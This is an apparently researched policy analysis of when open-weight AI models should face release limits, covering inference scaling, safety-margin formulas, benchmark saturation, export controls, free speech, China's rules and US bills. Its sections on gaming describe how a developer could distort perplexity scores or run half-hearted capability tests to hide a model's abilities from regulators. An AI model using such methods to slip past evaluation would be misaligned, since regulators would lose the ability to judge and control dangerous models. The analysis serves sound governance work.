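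The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the gains from running a model longer level off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any token budget. Using a tenth of the training compute for the same performance takes about 25 times as much inference compute. Running models longer will therefore not make every weak model dangerous.

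However, the point at which performance levels off has moved. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reach higher scores with large budgets, mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR staff have suggested this may help explain why OpenAI's losses began to fall faster in 2026 without a matching jump in capability scores. Their hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use extra tokens, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. If so, testing with a budget that was adequate for last year's models may understate the capabilities of this year's.

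Extra attempts help most when the model gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. Someone attacking a computer gets this feedback quickly, because an exploit either works or fails, while someone trying to grow a pathogen may have to wait days for a result. Extra running time therefore probably improves performance more in cybersecurity than in biology, although none of these benchmarks measured help with biological weapons.

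### Retesting after release

Davidson and colleagues argue that a developer who can monitor and restrict a hosted model needs a smaller safety margin at release. With an open-weight model, testers who discover a new ability can still warn defenders and help tighten the limit for the next release, but nobody can restrict the copies already in use.

Anyone with a copy of the model also decides how long to run it, which can be cheap. UK AISI put the price of 100 million tokens at $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's price, 100 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost $119. A regulator who looked only at the 5% success rate could easily underestimate the danger.

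In its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, UK AISI gave each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and more tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind may therefore be fairly robust, even though the underlying scores are too low. The low scores would then matter more for a fixed capability threshold, which depends on the scores themselves, than for a waiting period based on the lag.

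### A release limit with a safety margin

A regulator can allow for later gains by setting the release limit below the level it considers dangerous. Let *S* be the model's score in the release tests and *g* the elicitation gap on that day. A determined user could then already reach *S* + *g*. If better methods add *r* points a year and the regulator is concerned about the next *H* years, the model could eventually reach *S* + *g* + *rH*. To keep this from exceeding the dangerous level, *T*, the score must be no higher than:

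*R* = *T* − *g* − *rH*

For example, suppose that *T* is 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), *g* is 3 points and *H* is two years. If *r* is 6.9 points a year, Ivanov's estimate for models whose base models have the same perplexity, the release limit is 160 − 3 − (2 × 6.9) = 143.2. The ends of Ivanov's 95% interval, 4.8 and 9.0 points a year, give limits of 147.4 and 139.0.

The values of *T* and *g* are invented, and *r* comes from Ivanov's comparison of different finished models, not from tracking how much outsiders improved one published model. Outsiders may achieve smaller gains than Ivanov measured, because they usually have less computing power and worse data than the models' developers. They may also achieve larger gains, because they can use tools and teacher models that did not exist when the weights were released. Kaplan's examples of reinforcement learning raising scores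 at nearly constant loss have the same limitation, because they also compare different finished models.

The ECI measures general ability, so a model could stay below 160 and still become dangerous in cybersecurity. A regulator would need a separate *T*, *g* and *r* for each danger. The regulator could replace *rH* with the largest plausible gain to allow for a sudden jump like GLM-5.3's.

The formula also shows how much publication matters. If a developer retests a hosted model every three months and can restrict it immediately, *H* is only 0.25. The table keeps *T* at 160 and *g* at 3.

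| Case | *r* = 4.8 | *r* = 6.9 | *r* = 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, retested every three months | 155.8 | 155.3 | 154.8 |
| Open-weight model, two years of concern | 147.4 | 143.2 | 139.0 |
| Open-weight model, five years of concern | 133.0 | 122.5 | 112.0 |

With the middle value of *r*, the limit for an open-weight model is 12 points lower than for the hosted one over two years, and almost 33 points lower over five. These differences come entirely from the time when nobody can restrict the model.

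Choosing *H* is difficult because released weights remain usable indefinitely. One reasonable end point is when defences are adequate to the danger. Another is when better open-weight models are available, since few people would then improve an old one. But a strict release limit would delay those better models, so people would have reason to keep improving old ones for longer.

### What a wide margin costs

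Epoch AI scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. A release limit of 143.2 would block an open-weight model as capable as GPT-5, even though such a model would score ten points below the dangerous level in the example. If the period of concern is five years, the limit falls to 122.5, which would block even a model equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

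The best open-weight models have gained 13.3 points a year, so a margin of 16.8 points equals about 15 months of progress. During that time, hospitals, researchers and companies that need to run a model on their own machines would not have access to new models that never reached the dangerous level. The uncertainty in *r* alone means this period could range from about 11 to 19 months.

The margin has a smaller downside if a model scoring between 143.2 and 160 goes to specialists for more demanding tests instead of being refused release.

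Testers can also build a safety margin into how they count successes. Davidson and colleagues cite a policy Anthropic adopted in 2023, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. The 10% bar makes sense when an attacker can keep trying, because 22 independent attempts with a 10% chance of success give about a 90% chance that at least one will work. It makes less sense when a failed first attempt rules out another.

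### Measuring the gap

Better testing can replace some of the margin with evidence. In the gpt-oss study, for example, OpenAI measured part of *g* directly by fine-tuning its own model as an attacker might. But *g* accounts for only 3 of the 16.8 points in the illustration. Even perfect testing on release day would replace less than a fifth of the margin, and the rest would still depend on a forecast.

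The effect of more running time is the easiest gain to forecast. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a model is still improving when it reaches its token limit:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the growth is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. Growth of less than one point is described as weak. A regulator could require developers to raise the token budget until growth became weak. If the tests became too expensive before then, it could use the growth rate to estimate the remaining gain. UK AISI is developing such forecasts and "minimum informative budgets" for its own evaluations.

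Larger token budgets need not cost much. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the institute's 96 narrow cyber tasks would cost about $4,800. Time can be a tighter constraint than money. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and UK AISI and CAISI described their findings as preliminary.

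A curve may level off because the test software is limiting the model, so a plateau doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. Poor handling of long records, a cap on the number of steps or a time limit can each cause one. The forecast also assumes today's methods, so it doesn't account for a new form of fine-tuning or a better agent program.

The most direct way to estimate *r* would be to retest the same published models every year with the best methods available at the time. Published weights suit this because the developer can't change or withdraw them. After several years, regulators would know how much outsiders had gained from each model and how often large jumps occurred. The first results would come too late for the models in the study, but they could help set the margin for later ones.

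### When the tests wear out

Stronger elicitation also makes models more likely to solve nearly every task in a test. Their scores then no longer show which models are close to the dangerous level and which are far beyond it. This has already happened with UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate their time horizons. It keeps the limit so that it can still compare models, even though it knows the limit understates their time horizons.

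METR has faced the same difficulty in measuring time horizons, which it sets at a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was still 2.3 times the central estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

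Because so few tasks remained unsolved, small changes in the analysis began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake reduced the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on those of older models.

In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage by using harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them, so human performance there is no longer a useful upper bound.

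METR also added tasks that require more judgement, which models have not yet mastered. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these may stay difficult for longer, but their results depend on the markers' opinions, which a developer could challenge much more easily than a program's check of whether an exploit worked.

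Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects a fixed capability limit more than a forecast of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that equals more than four months of progress either way. A limit set at a 20-hour horizon could actually fall anywhere from about nine to 46 hours.

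Replacing saturated tests is also becoming more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model that can do half of the 32-hour tasks today would be followed within four months by one that can do half of a set of 64-hour tasks.

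Each time a test is replaced, the limit also has to be reset, because 40% on the new test does not mean the same as 40% on the old one. A regulator can find the equivalent limit by running both tests on the same models, including some just above and just below the old limit, and finding the score on the new test that separates the two groups. It would have to do this while the old test could still tell those models apart.

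## Can governments measure, check and enforce these triggers?

To apply a threshold, a regulator must get the measurement before the weights are public, make sure the developer took it honestly, and have some power over the developer. Training compute, perplexity and capability evaluations differ a lot in how easily a regulator can obtain and check them. Enforcement is difficult with all three because most developers of the strongest open-weight models are in China.

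### Timing, access and cost

| Metric | When it becomes available | Who can measure it | Access needed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimate before training, final figure after the last training run | The developer, with a cloud company able to confirm rented computing | Records of chip use, but not the weights | Almost nothing |
| Perplexity | Forecast before or early in training, measurement after pretraining | Anyone who can run the base model | Base weights, or a service that returns the probability of each token | A few hours of chip time |
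| Capability evaluations | After post-training, and again after each update | Specialist testers | An API for ordinary tests, the weights for hostile fine-tuning | About $5,000 for a set of automated cyber tests, weeks of expert work for a close case |

Trials with human subjects cost the most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, describes a test that compares the success rates of novices working through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack with and without the model. If 10% of novices succeeded unaided and the model raised this to 20%, the testers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

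A trial of that size could take months to organise. Kimi K3 launched 11 days before the planned release of its weights, so a regulator that first heard of it at launch would have had time only for quick tests. An early compute estimate would let the regulator book testers well ahead.

An assessment of how much risk a release adds comes last of all, because another company's release can change the answer overnight.

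Measuring perplexity takes little compute, but it requires both the base model and the held-out text. Sending the weights to the regulator creates another place they could be stolen from. If the regulator instead sends the text to the developer, the developer could train on it before taking the measurement. One solution is for the regulator to collect new text for each test and run the test on the developer's premises. Before revealing the text, the regulator would ask for a hash of the weights file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters even one number.

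After an open-weight release, anyone can also calculate the hash of the public file and check whether it matches the hash of the model that the testers approved. Outsiders have no equally simple way to check whether a company with a closed model is running the version it submitted.

### Splitting and under-reporting compute

A developer can keep each training run under a compute threshold by dividing up the work. Suppose it trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes four copies, trains each copy on a different subject with another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and merges the copies into one model. Each copy took 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting the shared base, but the merged model took 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold. To catch this, a rule has to count the compute from every run that contributed to the final weights.

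A single large run is harder to hide. About 12,000 Nvidia A100 chips, running at a third of their peak speed, would take three months to perform 10²⁵ operations, and a cloud company would notice a customer that large. But if a developer owns its chips, no cloud provider can contradict what it reports, and it needs fewer chips if they are newer. No one can work out the training compute from the published weights either.

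Loss provides a partial check on the training compute a developer reports. If the developer reports little compute but its model predicts text unusually well, it has either found a more efficient method or left something out of its report. In both cases, the regulator has good reason to test the model.

### Worsening the loss on purpose

Loss is easier to manipulate than compute because the developer controls what the model outputs. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but whenever a Z came up in the test text, it would give the correct token zero probability. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z would make the model's average loss infinite, and the model would seem too weak to cross any perplexity threshold.

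An infinite loss would be obvious, but a smaller increase might not be. A developer could alter the last step of the calculation to give each token 95% of its usual probability and spread the remaining 5% evenly over the whole vocabulary. The loss would rise by about 0.05, because −ln 0.95 is 0.051. On OpenAI's scale, that is most of the difference between a recent model's loss of 0.76 and the 0.70 at which Pachocki expects new abilities. The most likely token would stay the same at every step, so a user who always takes that token would get the same answers as before.

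This example supports Kaplan's view that loss is easy to game. A developer can worsen its model's loss this way while giving up almost no capability, whereas training less to stay under a compute limit produces a weaker model.

Larsen and colleagues think competent technical auditors might be able to catch such tricks by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by training the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Reading the code should reveal the 5% change, and brief training on ordinary text could teach the other model to use the letter Z. But this extra training is a form of elicitation, which perplexity was supposed to make unnecessary.

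Auditors would also face unclear cases. Larsen and colleagues ask what would count as gaming if a company trained its model to predict several tokens at once or fill in gaps in a text, rather than only predict the next token. The same question arises if the company changes its tokenizer in some odd way, or trains on data that worsens the loss and is hard to counteract later. Companies can have honest reasons for such choices. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 to predict an additional token ahead because this improved its performance.

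Even so, Larsen and colleagues consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it involves a concrete number. They think a third party could easily build a shared test set, and they would want a third party to judge whether companies comply.

### Half-hearted tests

A developer can get a low score on a capability test without falsifying anything, by using a small token budget, a basic agent program, or a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because of refusals alone. This gaming is hard to prove because nobody knows for certain what a more thorough test would have found.

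A regulator could set the token budget, tools and fine-tuning methods in advance and repeat a random sample of the tests itself. This depends on the science of testing, which is still immature. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations "are not on track for the role they are expected to play".

Outside auditors could do some of this work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason not to check too closely.

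Once the weights are public, anyone can repeat the tests with better methods, so a developer that tested carelessly is likely to be caught. Whether that risk deters developers depends on the penalty. If publishing early is worth $200 million to a company and the regulator has an 80% chance of proving that its tests were inadequate, the fine has to exceed $250 million to deter it. The regulator also has to be able to collect the fine, which is doubtful if the company has no assets or customers in the country.

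### What export law can reach

American export law largely exempts open weights. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology or software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Open-weight models generally meet this definition once their developers post them. The AI Diffusion Rule kept this exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule from November, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and notes that the government never enforced it.

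In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control access to hosted models instead. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than the chips that train it. The department later reversed the decision on Fable 5.

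Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. Lawfare presents the release as a response to American policy. Z.AI must have trained the model well before the order, so the order probably influenced the marketing and perhaps the release date, but not the decision to build it. Still, the order had cut off access to two models that Anthropic could monitor and restrict, and potential customers could use GLM-5.2 instead, which nobody could recall.

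Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target chokepoints, meaning stages that developers or users cannot easily avoid and that a government can block. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate. The November rule restricts exports of American chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing remotely to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who their customers are.

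The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models and give American officials a better idea of how much compute Chinese developers use. But it restricts safe and dangerous models alike and doesn't affect weights that are already public. According to an article in Just Security, export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when open-weight releases and developer networks have spread innovation around the world. The article is about which country leads in AI, but extra time is more useful for safety, provided that defenders use it to prepare.

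### Free speech

A law against publishing weights might also violate the free speech protections of the First Amendment to the US Constitution. US courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel found that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction on speech imposed before publication. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

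Weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can learn what an author meant by reading trillions of numbers. Researchers publish weights to communicate their results, however, and courts have not yet decided whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unclear and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

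The Supreme Court's main guidance on licensing speech comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It requires the censor to decide within a short, fixed period, to bear the burden of proof, and to submit to prompt review by a court. If judges applied these standards to model releases, they would favour a published limit on compute or perplexity, which leaves officials little discretion, over a "holistic judgment" of many test results, which leaves them a lot. A long trial of novices would be hard to fit within the short deadline, and the burden of proof would make it harder for officials to refuse a release merely because testers could not rule out a dangerous ability.

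### The debate over banning Chinese models

In July 2026, American officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a restriction triggered by a model's country of origin rather than its capabilities. Supporters of open weights opposed restrictions, arguing in a letter published by Microsoft (2026) that American leadership in AI depends on a strong, open ecosystem that spreads to every sector, not on one frontier model.

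In early November, when a ban on open-weight models was still hypothetical, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The government could forbid American companies to use or host the models and order American websites to remove the files, but copies would remain on servers elsewhere. As Amodei had objected in July, attackers would ignore a ban that businesses obeyed.

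The Trump administration's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts American open-weight models. According to Hess, the White House has no plans to publish the review's framework, so outsiders cannot check what measurement, if any, decides which models the review covers.

Limits on what the government buys and runs are easier to enforce. Lawfare notes that the annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Seven senators also urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the programme that removed Huawei equipment from American networks. Such measures can protect the government from spying and dependence on a rival's technology without needing a capability threshold, but they do not stop hackers from using the same models.

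Europeans have a similar worry about dependence. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that American companies keep their best models closed, while Chinese models dominate open-weight use. It argues that Europeans who uncritically adopt Chinese open-weight models to escape their reliance on American companies would exchange one dependency for another.

### China's own controls

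China's government is best placed to enforce a trigger on Chinese open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) is certain that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Because officials allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster concludes that they did not consider the risk unacceptable.

Open releases benefit China by getting its technology used around the world and helping its start-ups attract investors and staff. A company with too few chips to serve every customer can also let customers run the model themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's policy, because the state already monitors its domestic internet closely and the most capable models need expensive hardware. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to change it.

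China's draft export controls, published two months later, partly support this. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson said that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and that it would endanger national and common security if non-state groups acquired it.

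*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the American security think tank CNAS, presents the draft as a potential shift in China's approach. However, companies could still release open-weight models fairly easily. According to the spokesperson, the government would issue the automatic licences for open releases almost as soon as a company applied.

Until the final rules take effect, MOFCOM requires exporters to register and to state the technology's recipient, destination country, use and expected price. A developer that publishes weights for everyone can't know most of this in advance. Open releases have continued anyway. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the registration requirement began, and the model is well above the draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters.

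Officials might treat an open-weight model differently if they regarded it as a tool for generating malicious code, because Chinese law bars companies from exporting prohibited technology. GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model that can also write working exploits. The draft's effect on such models will therefore depend on how officials distinguish a hacking technology from a general model that is good at hacking. Making that distinction would in practice require some kind of capability threshold.

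AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft covers deploying models overseas but excludes API access. The table compares this with the American measures.

| How foreign users get the model | American measures | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API | Licence required for two Anthropic models in June 2026, in an order the government later reversed | No licence |
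| As a copy installed abroad | Licence required above 10²⁶ FLOP under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced | Licence required for restricted technology, automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own overseas cloud |
| As published weights | Exempt | Automatic licence |

Both governments are lenient towards publication, although it is the hardest of the three to reverse.

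### A trigger that stops at the border

If the United States alone barred dangerous open-weight releases, attackers could download a Chinese model instead. Withholding a model like Amazon's Ergo, which at release trailed the best closed models by much more than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did, would therefore prevent little misuse and give American companies another reason to build on Chinese models. A domestic bar makes sense mainly for a model that would be ahead of every foreign open-weight model in the dangerous ability that prompts the bar.

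The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. This gives the EU some influence over foreign developers that want European customers, but they can withdraw from that market. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models withheld permission from people and companies based in the EU. The licence stopped law-abiding European businesses from using the models but could not keep the files out of Europe.

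Governments can still evaluate a model whose release they cannot prevent, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Governments can use such results to warn software companies and hospitals that attackers will soon have a better tool, and to tell them roughly how much better.

Which metric is most practical depends on where the developer is based. Compute is the easiest to obtain from a domestic company, but a foreign company may have no duty to report it or to let officials test its base model. If the company offers the finished model through an API, officials can run capability tests without the company's help, but not hostile fine-tuning.

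A trigger that China and the United States both applied would avoid much of this problem. China's commerce ministry says it favours talks with other countries on the spread of AI technology and on loss of control. But each government would have to let outsiders check its own companies' compute records, base weights and dangerous-capability results, which are among the things companies and governments most want to keep secret.

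### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Requirements for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
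| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards |

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July, used developer size as a trigger. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the duties would have included independent audits and incident reports and varied with the developer's size. Such a trigger spares small companies, as a high compute threshold does, but it could miss one that used post-training to make a powerful open-weight base model dangerous.

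The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or limit the inputs used to develop them. Those inputs include training compute, so CAISI could presumably cap it. CAISI might also be able to use perplexity to measure the growth in capabilities. Like Pachocki's limits, these would apply to the pace of development. For release decisions, the bill relies on the government's tests and safety standards.

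A regulator can only block the release of an open-weight model before it is published, so requiring approval in advance, as the MONITOR Act does, would suit these models well. But Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as in effect making the Trump administration's current approach official, and that approach exempts American open-weight models. If Congress copied the exemption too, the bill would not cover the releases that are hardest to correct.

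The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could discourage careless releases, but if someone had modified an open-weight model, a court might struggle to decide whether that person or the original developer was responsible.

None of the proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with formal support from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor as of September. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

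Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The leading open-weight models have gained 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At that rate, they would gain about 20 points in 18 months, which is the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

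### Combining the metrics

A regulator does not have to choose a single metric. Heim and Koessler want compute to select models for closer scrutiny, and Larsen and colleagues regard perplexity limits as one possible component of a larger set of rules. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiered release for open-weight models, along with investment in safeguards and in society's preparedness. A combined system for releases could work like this:

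1. Before training, a developer that expects to cross a low compute threshold notifies the regulator and supplies a forecast of the model's loss.
2. After pretraining, the regulator measures the loss on new text. If it is below a set level, or well below the forecast, every later version built on that base model has to undergo full capability tests before release.
3. Before publication, testers evaluate the finished model, including after hostile fine-tuning, and compare the results with limits that include a safety margin. The regulator then decides whether the developer may publish the weights, must release the model in stages, or must hold it back.

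The forecast in step 1 makes the loss measurement more informative. Suppose a developer predicts a loss of 0.76 from its compute and its earlier models, but the finished base model reaches 0.71. The training has worked much better than expected, and the regulator learns this before post-training begins.

Which models are tested depends heavily on whether a model must cross both thresholds or only one. The table applies the EU's compute threshold and an illustrative perplexity threshold of 0.56 bits per byte to the four base models that DeepSeek compared in 2024.

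| Base model | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | At or below 0.56 bits per byte | Tested if the rule requires both | Tested if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2 | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | No | No | No |

Measuring loss only for models above the compute threshold would miss DeepSeek-V3. A regulator that wants to miss few models should test any model that crosses either threshold, which requires measuring loss for many models below the compute threshold. This rule would still miss Qwen2.5 72B, despite its strong exam score.

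Compute and perplexity tend to miss the same dangerous models, because neither metric detects much of what post-training adds. This limits the benefit of using both. If each caught 80% of dangerous models and their misses were unrelated, only 4% would escape both. But if 15% of dangerous models were dangerous because of post-training and escaped both for that reason, the two together could catch at most 85%, however well they detected the rest.

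The additional false alarms would be affordable to check. If each metric wrongly flagged a fifth of 98 harmless models, independently of the other, about 35 of them would need tests. At about $4,800 per model, a first round of automated cyber tests would cost roughly $170,000.

A combined system is also harder to game. A developer that hides part of its compute has to explain why its loss is so low. If it worsens its loss instead, it has to explain why the model falls short of the developer's forecast. A developer could submit a false forecast to match a false loss, but both would have to be consistent with its compute records and earlier models.

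Ivanov's results imply that a base model that neither filter flagged at release can still be used later to build a dangerous one. Retesting every version of a base model would deal with cases like GLM-5.3, but only flagged base models would be retested. Both filters may also miss specialised biology tools, since these use little compute and loss on ordinary text is not a meaningful measure for a model trained on DNA.

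The capability tests in step 3 decide the outcome, and the earlier steps don't make those tests more accurate. A developer can still test half-heartedly if the regulator lets it run the tests itself. Even a pass from honest testing can go out of date after release, and the system can't control people who modify models that are already public.

All three steps depend on the developer's cooperation. A regulator in Washington could not compel Moonshot, which is in China, to provide a compute estimate or base weights before another release. The regulator could only test the model through the API before Moonshot published the weights, and if Moonshot published them on launch day, the regulator could not test the model before its release at all.
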